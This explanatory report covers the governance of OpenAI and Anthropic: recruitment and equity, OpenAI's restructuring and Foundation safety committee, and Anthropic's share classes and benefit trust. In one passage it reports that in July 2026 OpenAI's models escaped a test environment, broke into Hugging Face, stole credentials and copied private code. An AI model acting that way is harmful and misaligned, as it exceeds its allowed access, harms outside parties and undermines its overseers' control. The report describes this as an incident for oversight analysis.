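This meant that OpenAI, unlike in 2016, could offer a claim on its own growth to recruits who could get valuable stock at Google or Facebook. It also reversed Altman's 2015 plan by tying researchers' gains directly to what they built and how well it sold. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Time notes, the staff who pressed for his return held valuable equity in the company.

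### Why people followed Anthropic's founders

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei had been its vice president for research and had written most of its charter, which committed it to developing powerful AI safely. Some of the seven had also long been interested in charity. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now the chief science officer, shared a car to an academic event as doctoral students and spent the ride discussing which causes could do the most good.

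Anthropic's founders took a risk when they left OpenAI in 2021 to start a new company. To a researcher who doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety, that risk was some evidence that the founders meant what they said. But they also received stakes in the new company that would later be worth about $20 billion each, so someone motivated mainly by money could have made the same move if they were confident enough that the company would succeed.

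The founders chose their legal structure against the usual advice of venture capitalists, which is to innovate on the product but keep a conventional form of business. Amodei told Time that markets handle many things well, but that AI could harm people outside the transaction, for example if models acted autonomously or disrupted the economy. The founders also split their shares equally, a deliberate sacrifice by Amodei, who as chief executive could normally have expected more than a seventh.

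Anthropic's early investors were another signal to recruits. AccessIPOs' *Anthropic Stock* lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funded AI safety research before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Investors with that history seemed more likely than an ordinary fund to tolerate a delayed product.

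It is doubtful how much comfort a recruit could take from this, because the same list includes venture capital firms and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It also includes Sam Bankman-Fried, who promised large sums to safety causes and whose fraud brought down his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in 2022. FTX had bought much of one class of Anthropic's stock, though Time reports that this class had no votes. According to a spokesperson, Moskovitz and Tuna took a more costly step in 2025, moving their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit from it personally.

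### Matching employees' gifts of shares

Anthropic's pay also includes a match for employees who donate some of their equity to charity. *Shape how AI meets the world*, a company page for job applicants, lists the current terms as one share to the same cause for each share donated, on up to 25% of an employee's grant.

Earlier recruits got much better terms. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, philosopher Joe Carlsmith's post about his move in November 2025, someone who appears to work at Anthropic wrote that relatively early employees have a three-to-one match on up to half of their equity. The less generous terms seem to apply to people who joined from about 2025.

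The table shows what each version does to a grant of 100,000 shares if the employee donates the maximum.

| | Early terms | Later terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee gives | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Charities receive | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Employee keeps | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Value of the charities' shares at $83 | $16.6 million | $4.2 million |

The match selects for altruistic applicants without requiring low pay. To an applicant with no interest in charity, the grant is worth 100,000 shares under either set of terms. An applicant who values a donated dollar as highly as a dollar kept would value the early package at 250,000 shares and the later one at 125,000. Anthropic reduced the match as it grew, so a rival would have had to offer that person two and a half times as much stock to compete with the early terms, but only 25% more to compete with the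 later ones.

Employees' promises to donate can also be more binding than the founders' pledge. The same commenter had made a legally binding commitment to give half of their equity to charities, and expected to donate most of the rest.

Other shareholders pay for the match because the additional shares dilute their stakes. AsiaOne reports that the matching shares are Class N stock, which carries no votes, so charities get money but no say in the company. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg described a non-cash expense in the accounts Anthropic showed prospective investors before the IPO, and presented it as a sign of both the sums going to charities and the cost to shareholders.

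### Did the mission bring people in and keep them?

Some evidence fits the idea that these signals worked. Jan Leike, one of two leaders of OpenAI's safety work who resigned in May 2024, complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, Time reported. His public reason for leaving makes his move better evidence than an ordinary change of employer, but it is one case, and Anthropic could also offer him equity.

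Anthropic has looked for staff among people who worry about AI. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, regard AI as a serious danger. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory together had fewer than half as many people registered.

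Still, 30 people are a tiny part of a company that had 5,300 employees by November 2026. Anthropic tells applicants that the mission is "what we're all here for", and also promises competitive salaries and equity. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Accepting such an offer doesn't show whether a person cares about safety. Taking a pay cut to join OpenAI in 2015 or 2016 is better evidence of motive than joining Anthropic during its boom years.

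A high retention rate would be weak evidence that employees believed in the mission, because people with no interest in it would also have stayed for the money. The price of an Anthropic share rose more than tenfold between the funding rounds of March 2025 and May 2026. A $500,000 award granted at the start of that period, vesting over four years, would have been worth more than $5 million by the end. An employee who left then would have forfeited the unvested part, worth over $3.5 million.

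Unvested awards give people a much stronger reason to stay than restrictions on selling do. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne, but someone who resigns can normally keep the shares they have already earned and sell them later. Anthropic included former employees when it arranged for staff to sell up to $6 billion of stock in February 2026.

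Employees' motives were also hard to infer from that sale. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, and attributed this to staff believing the company was worth more than its $380 billion valuation. An employee who planned to donate everything and one who wanted to get as rich as possible would both have kept their shares. According to the commenter who described the donation match, many altruistic colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier sales to buy more shares through their options, expecting to have more to give away later.

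Colleagues were another reason to join. Carlsmith saw it as a benefit that so many people at Anthropic shared his concerns, and he wanted to work with those most likely to put AI safety methods into practice. A researcher with no strong views on safety may also want to work with the best people in the field. This makes it hard to tell whether the mission or the colleagues attracted a researcher. If a signal of the company's mission attracts the first few excellent researchers, later ones have a reason to join even if they don't care about the signal. Musk was counting on this in 2015, when he told OpenAI's first staff that their most important task was to recruit the best people.

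### Did the signals draw cautious people into speeding up AI?

Critics object that when a company persuades researchers who fear AI to help build it, the industry gains skilled people who might otherwise have stayed out, and the technology arrives sooner. On this view, even the most cautious recruits end up working for a company that has to race. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier, because it believes that good safety research requires its own leading models.

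Altman began his first email to Musk by saying that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Years later, a reader of *OpenAI email archives* replied that OpenAI's founders had joined an arms race to steer it and had made things much worse. Another reader thought that DeepMind had faced no real competition until Musk backed OpenAI.

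In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith set out the case against his own move. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He accepted that Anthropic adds to the AI race. He also took seriously the complaint that it already employs too much of the AI safety community, which could make people think alike, discourage them from criticising the company, and leave the field exposed if Anthropic goes wrong.

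His main reply was that the AI industry seemed worse when he imagined it without Anthropic, because a leading company can do things that outsiders cannot. It can share credible evidence that its own models are dangerous, set an example in how to test them, and give informed support to regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. But he also argued that a person can do good inside a harmful organisation, so the company's overall effect did not have to determine his own choice.

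The disagreement is largely about what would have happened if cautious researchers had stayed away, which neither side can observe. If other companies would have built equally capable systems at nearly the same time, their joining does little harm and may improve what gets built. If their talent noticeably speeds up the whole industry, they have to achieve a great deal from the inside to make up for it.

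Defenders can point to Carlsmith, who joined to help write the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, a job that exists only inside a company that trains such models. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told Time that the founders had wanted to avoid being "railroaded" into launching a model before they were sure it was safe, even though each extra week of testing loses the company some commercial advantage. These examples show what safety-minded staff are there to do, but they are weaker evidence that a company without such staff would have built something more dangerous.

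Ownership complicates the reply, because the people who are supposed to change the company also profit from its growth. One commenter on Carlsmith's post asked why someone judging whether Claude was safe would accept shares that could lose a huge amount of value if it wasn't. An Anthropic employee responded that they rarely thought about the value of their equity when arguing internally for costly safety measures. Another reader objected that people are often unaware of what influences them. That is a fair point, and Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 admission supports it.

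Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to take the equity for the time being, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom. He also thought that if safety researchers gave up their shares to remove the conflict and received nothing in return, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making AI more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money would move to the better-paid work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash.

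Another commenter pointed out that equity can make a warning more persuasive inside the company. An employee who tells colleagues to delay a launch is also sending a costly signal, because the employee will lose money along with them.

The problem extends beyond the staff, because employees may donate to the non-profits that check Anthropic's safety claims. Transformer reports a prediction that donors from the industry will be reluctant to fund groups that want to halt it. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Several other safety organisations have no published policy on gifts from employees of AI labs.

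A decision to stop would be the hardest test of the cautious recruits' influence. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has said, speaking only for himself, that he would want no part of developing an AI that could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of intending to do so. In a more ambiguous case, whether he favored a pause would depend on whether it would lead governments and other companies to act or just let competitors continue without Anthropic.

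## What non-profit control of OpenAI commits it to

A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business, can order the company to hold back an AI model, even if the company's own risk limits would allow its release. So if an employee thinks a release should be stopped, there is someone with the legal power to stop it. This power is the strongest remaining part of a much broader commitment that OpenAI has narrowed since it was founded as a charity in 2015.

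### From a charity to capped returns

OpenAI's founding certificate, quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, established the charity to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would "benefit the public", and OpenAI would seek to release it as open source "when applicable". Because that qualifier let the directors decide when to release technology as open source, the certificate never obliged OpenAI to publish everything it made.

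OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

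In 2019, OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors, and moved its employees into them. The non-profit's board still ran the whole organisation. One subsidiary's partnership agreement required it to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, and OpenAI advised investors on its website to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation".

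OpenAI also limited what investors could earn, to at most 100 times what they had put in. An investor's payout was the smaller of two sums:

**payout = the lesser of (the investor's share of profits) and (cap multiple × amount invested)**

Suppose an investor put in $10 million, with their return capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $300 million, they kept all of it. If it came to $4 billion, they kept $1 billion and the other $3 billion went to the non-profit.

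A cap that high matters only if the company becomes enormously profitable. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI soon after ChatGPT's release. At the full multiple, it could have received $1 trillion, twice OpenAI's total value in October 2025, before the non-profit got any of the excess. Some investors may have had lower caps, and OpenAI has not disclosed the final terms.

The non-profit also kept the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so if OpenAI had built it, the directors could in principle have declined to sell it.

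### The plan to end non-profit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" its business. The non-profit would have become a minority shareholder with its own staff, making grants in areas like health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that this would have ended most state oversight of the business, because attorneys general supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled the business.

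The price was also in dispute. A buyer normally pays extra for control of a company, and The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen put that premium at $30 billion or more. News reports in January 2025 valued the non-profit's entire proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the company valuation used.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. A coalition of organisations, now numbering more than 60 according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, campaigned to keep OpenAI's charitable assets in public service. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General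 Action* (2025) said the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

OpenAI had dropped the most contested part of the plan before it sent that reply, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The office has reason to overstate its influence, but OpenAI did need both attorneys general not to object, and it gave up something it had publicly said it wanted.

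### Who owns the new company and who controls it

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped stock. OpenAI published the percentages below, and the dollar values are based on its valuation of about $500 billion at the time.

| Holder | Share of economic value | Worth in October 2025 | Power over the board |
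| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | about 27% | about $135 billion | Can vote with other shareholders to remove directors |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | about $235 billion | Can vote with other shareholders to remove directors |

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors, rather than through its 26% stake. It could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the company's board. It could also keep that stock and give up control, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI leaves the decision to relinquish the Class N shares to the Foundation's own board.

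Other shareholders have one check on the Foundation, and for now it is weak. Under the company's certificate, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote, the Foundation's 26% is not quite enough to block such a vote alone, but its opponents would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements. The check will grow stronger if OpenAI issues more stock and dilutes the Foundation.

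A much larger weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman, who runs the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance".

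Most members of the Foundation's board are also directors of the company, so when the board decides whether to dismiss the company's directors, they are judging themselves. As Foundation directors they owe a duty to the charity's mission, but as company directors they must usually balance that mission against shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means almost nothing.

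### What the attorneys general required

California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments. The most important requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when they make decisions about safety and security.

Suppose fixing a dangerous flaw in a model would delay its release by three months and cost OpenAI $2 billion. Another public benefit corporation's directors could weigh the $2 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the money. They could probably consider the cost when deciding whether to lobby against a new AI law, though, because the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying or other commercial choices that might conflict with the mission.

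The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require changes or halt a release. The agreement with California also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.

Several other commitments protect the Foundation's position or keep the states informed:

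- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or issue more Class N stock.
- A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management, though the board itself judges whether a director's other interests compromise them.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.
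- Senior executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change.

The last of these gives the attorney general a warning rather than a veto. If Bonta or a successor objected to a deal, they would probably have to persuade a court to stop it. They could rely on the agreement, which sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides consent in writing. These terms make the commitments much firmer than an ordinary company's promises about its values.

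The states also had OpenAI keep its charter, a short statement of the principles it will use to pursue its mission. In it, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI has to publish the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it legally binds the company. OpenAI has said little in public about how it regards the promise now.

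### What changed when the caps went

Removing the profit caps means the Foundation will get more if OpenAI does fairly well, but less if it does spectacularly well. Under the old structure, the Foundation reportedly had about 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps. It now has 26% of the equity and no claim on the excess.

The table compares the two, assuming that investors and staff could together have received at most $1 trillion under the caps. That limit is invented, because OpenAI has not published the real one. The table also does not account for dilution.

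| Total eventually paid out | Non-profit's part with caps | Non-profit's part with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the non-profit does better under the new structure until OpenAI pays out about $1.35 trillion, and above that the old structure would have been better. If the old structure had limited investors and staff to $200 billion, that threshold would have been roughly $270 billion.

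The founders of the capped company were worried about the future in the bottom row, where AGI brings one company an extraordinary share of the world's wealth. The caps reserved most of that money for the public. The new structure gives the non-profit, which represents the public, much more money in ordinary futures, but in the extreme one it leaves 74% of the gains to other shareholders.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's stock price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant would then offset some of the loss, but outsiders can't work out how much without knowing the number of shares. It also means that the charity whose committee can delay a model gains more if the company grows very fast, which Not For Private Gain raises as a concern.

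OpenAI also gave up its promise about AGI. The Foundation has no special right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety and the board, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. Microsoft did agree that its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods will end in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

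### Musk's lawsuit

In 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman. He had funded OpenAI in its early years and by then owned a competitor, xAI. He claimed they had turned an organisation founded as an open, non-profit laboratory into a business for their own and Microsoft's benefit. He sought $150 billion, more than the Foundation's stake was worth at the restructuring.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that a traditional non-profit could never have paid for the computing it needed, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was still involved. The founders' emails from 2017 confirm the second point, showing that Musk spent that summer negotiating over a for-profit company.

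*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide which side was right in the underlying dispute. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case.

The May 2026 verdict meant that Musk could not recover money from OpenAI on these claims because he had missed the legal deadline, which applies whether or not a claim has merit. The verdict did not decide whether the founders broke a promise to donors, or whether the 2019 subsidiaries and the 2025 structure are each consistent with the charity's purpose. An appeal would have to address the deadline before any court could consider those questions.

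The verdict in Musk's case also did not settle OpenAI's obligations to the states. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and California's agreement expressly reserves all of its attorney general's rights. If the Foundation's directors neglect the mission in 2027, either state can act, regardless of what Musk knew or should have known years earlier.

The trial did produce sworn testimony about how the Foundation uses its powers, on which very little had been public.

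### The Foundation's wealth and its giving

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The article does not name its source for these figures, but the equity value is plausible because the same stake had been worth $130 billion two months earlier.

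In 2025 the Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about 2.5 cents for every $100 it held.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned ordinary stock for only two months. The OpenAI Foundation's tax return appears to show net assets of $14 million at the end of 2024. The restructuring then replaced a claim on distant profits, which had no agreed price, with shares that have a price. Shares in an unlisted company are also harder to spend than cash, because the Foundation would first have to find buyers or borrow against them.

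The Foundation's later promises are much larger. At the restructuring, it committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to technical work on "AI resilience", which means getting the benefits of AI while limiting its risks. It set no timetable. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take 25 years, while Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026.

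By September 2026 the Foundation's holdings were worth close to $200 billion, so $1 billion was about 0.5% of them. American law requires a private foundation to spend roughly 5% of its assets each year, which would be about $10 billion here. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to meet this requirement. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that it still qualifies as a public charity, a category with looser rules.

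The Foundation's giving also creates conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the Foundation helped to launch RAISE US, a non-profit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute as companies. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's money subsidised the business's shareholders. OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity involves far more money. OpenAI has not clarified whether its 5% would come from the Foundation. If it did, the Foundation would lose about a fifth of its shares, while the other shareholders would lose none of theirs.

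### Does the Foundation really control the company?

The best evidence that the Foundation's control is real comes from Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. These product decisions, made by a body with no duty to shareholders, count against Weissman's charge in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business.

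Kolter doesn't say how long the delays lasted or what the company lost because of them. A company might accept a two-week delay without complaint but resist if the committee asked for six months while a competitor was about to overtake it. When the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the company's staff and investors fiercely opposed the decision, and he was back within days.

The restructuring is also evidence that non-profit control matters. If it had no drawbacks for OpenAI, the company's leaders would have had little reason to spend months trying to end it. The critics at Not For Private Gain, who had campaigned against the whole plan, judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

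Ten months later the same group was less encouraged. The Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff overseeing the company. Its safety committee consisted of part-time directors, while the company had thousands of employees. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. By September it had not done so, and had instead added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

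Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked at the trial about safety researchers at the non-profit, he replied that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's legal powers. Still, the description is odd coming from its chair, because the Foundation can halt the release of any model.

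The hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later.

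Not For Private Gain lists the company as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That goes somewhat further than the evidence. Careless testing is a safety failure, but the rule forbids directors from weighing profit, and nobody has shown that they did. It is more telling that nothing public shows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, which is a much weaker role than preventing the break-in would have been.

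*Amoral Drift* reports that other companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, tend to do well financially. They seem better at keeping their mission when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers, and they also flourish when those directors think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards may help its directors think like owners, but they are close to the opposite of separating directors from managers.

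*Amoral Drift* also argues that the usual defences guard against the wrong people. OpenAI built its structure to resist profit-seeking shareholders, but it also depends on scarce researchers and Microsoft's computing power, and it gave both the researchers and Microsoft large stakes in its growth. The Foundation can outvote them in appointing directors but cannot easily replace them if they threaten to leave.

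OpenAI is reportedly planning an IPO for 2027 or sooner. Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake and make it easier to assemble a two-thirds vote to remove its directors, though its Class N shares would still let it name their successors. OpenAI has not yet confirmed that the Class N rights, or the safety committee's contract with the company, would stay the same after the IPO.

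## How Anthropic's founders hold most votes with few shares

Control of Anthropic depends largely on two shares, neither of which has any claim on profits. A company owned by the founders holds one, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other and uses it to elect most of the board. The power to appoint directors is therefore split between the founders and trustees with no financial interest in the company, whereas at OpenAI one non-profit holds special stock that lets it appoint every director.

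### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has different stock for public investors, employees, founders, business partners and the trust, with terms set out in the registration statement it filed in October 2026.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
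| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing most of the directors | None |

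Class N stock lets Anthropic take money from its suppliers without giving them votes. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought it in the $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as control over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

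A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot vote its 14.6% of Anthropic in general matters, but an unaffiliated buyer of those shares could. OpenAI also has Class N stock, but it carries the right to appoint the directors.

### A general shareholder vote

The founder share belongs to a limited liability company whose seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Benjamin Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

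The share always counts for 50.1% of the general vote, however much new stock Anthropic issues. The founders' ordinary shares add another 8.6 percentage points, for a total of nearly 59%, if all of Amazon's and Google's stock is Class N. In that case, at most about 9.7 billion shares carry ordinary votes, and the founders own roughly 17% of them. The true total is probably a little higher, because other holders also have Class N stock.

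Suppose an outside investor proposes that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests. If every outside shareholder with a vote supports the proposal and all the founders oppose it, it gets about 41% of the vote and fails. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the public's Class A votes will usually make no difference to the result.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that unless most of the co-founders agree on how to vote the founder share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. In the safety-testing example, suppose three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one will not take a side. If 70% of the Class A votes favour the proposal, the founder share's votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes with 70%.

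Four founders who agree can therefore control a majority of the general vote while together owning about 7% of the company. No single founder can do this, unlike at companies where one person has the deciding votes. The Amodei siblings, voting together, would still need two other founders to reach a majority.

The founder share has no fixed end date, but it expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. According to Popular AI, disagreements are decided by a majority of the continuing founders, so if only three were left, two of them could direct the vote. At today's holdings, those two would own about 3.6% of Anthropic, or about 0.7% if each had given away 80% of their stock.

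Founders also keep their say in how the share is voted after giving away as much as 98% of their stock, according to Lichtenberg. A founder with 240 million shares who gave away that much would have the same voice in the founders' company as before, but would own only 4.8 million shares, a tiny percentage of Anthropic worth about $400 million at the IPO price.

### The election of the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The general vote fills three, so the founders can choose all three directors if they agree. The trust elects the other four directors and can remove them. The founders' 50.1% does not count in those elections, so they cannot replace the trust's directors by outvoting it.

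Under the new structure, investors lost the power to elect their own director. In early October, before the IPO, the LessWrong user loops (2026) went through the board seat by seat in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock, which venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. Anthropic had created an investors' seat in 2023 to give investors direct representation on the board "into the future". Now the founders, with their majority of the votes, decide every seat that the trust does not.

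The trust's directors in early October were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was empty; Jay Kreps had resigned from it in May.

With one trust seat vacant, the board has three directors from each side. According to loops, the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Until the trust filled the seat, Amodei could therefore prevail in an evenly split vote, provided he had no conflict of interest.

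One of the four trust seats requires an additional approval, according to a diagram of the final prospectus in Zinner's article, which does not name the approver. Without that approval, the trust can fill only three seats, one short of a majority. An approver independent of management might only keep out unsuitable candidates. But if the founders or directors they chose hold the approval, they could delay the trust's majority by refusing one candidate after another. The danger would be greater if the chief executive kept the power to break ties after the IPO.

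Large changes to Anthropic generally need the support of both the trust's directors and the founders. Under Delaware law, a merger or charter change usually requires the board's approval before shareholders vote on it. The trust's directors could therefore block a sale at the board, and the founders could vote down a sale that the board approved.

Shareholders do not vote on some other decisions. The trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if every shareholder wanted him to stay. This is the trust's strongest formal power, though its directors do not have to do what the trustees want.

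### What the trust is for

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains why the company created the trust. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with Anthropic, but members of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous model cannot. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors consider those people's interests but gives the directors no incentive to do so.

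To solve this, the company created a trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes for directors but does not gain when the share price rises. The trust must use its powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the interests it has to weigh as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than ordinary business. For example, they could give the company's leaders reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market.

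Anthropic gave the trust power over the board gradually. In 2023, the plan was for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The earlier charter, which LessWrong users discussed under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set the last step for May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026.

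The trustees choose directors and give advice, but Popular AI notes that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. The company must notify them before certain major steps. In the certificate that loops read, those steps included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trustees time to appeal to their directors, but does not let them veto these steps.

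Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. That fits the filing if the article means that the trust can stop them through the directors it elects.

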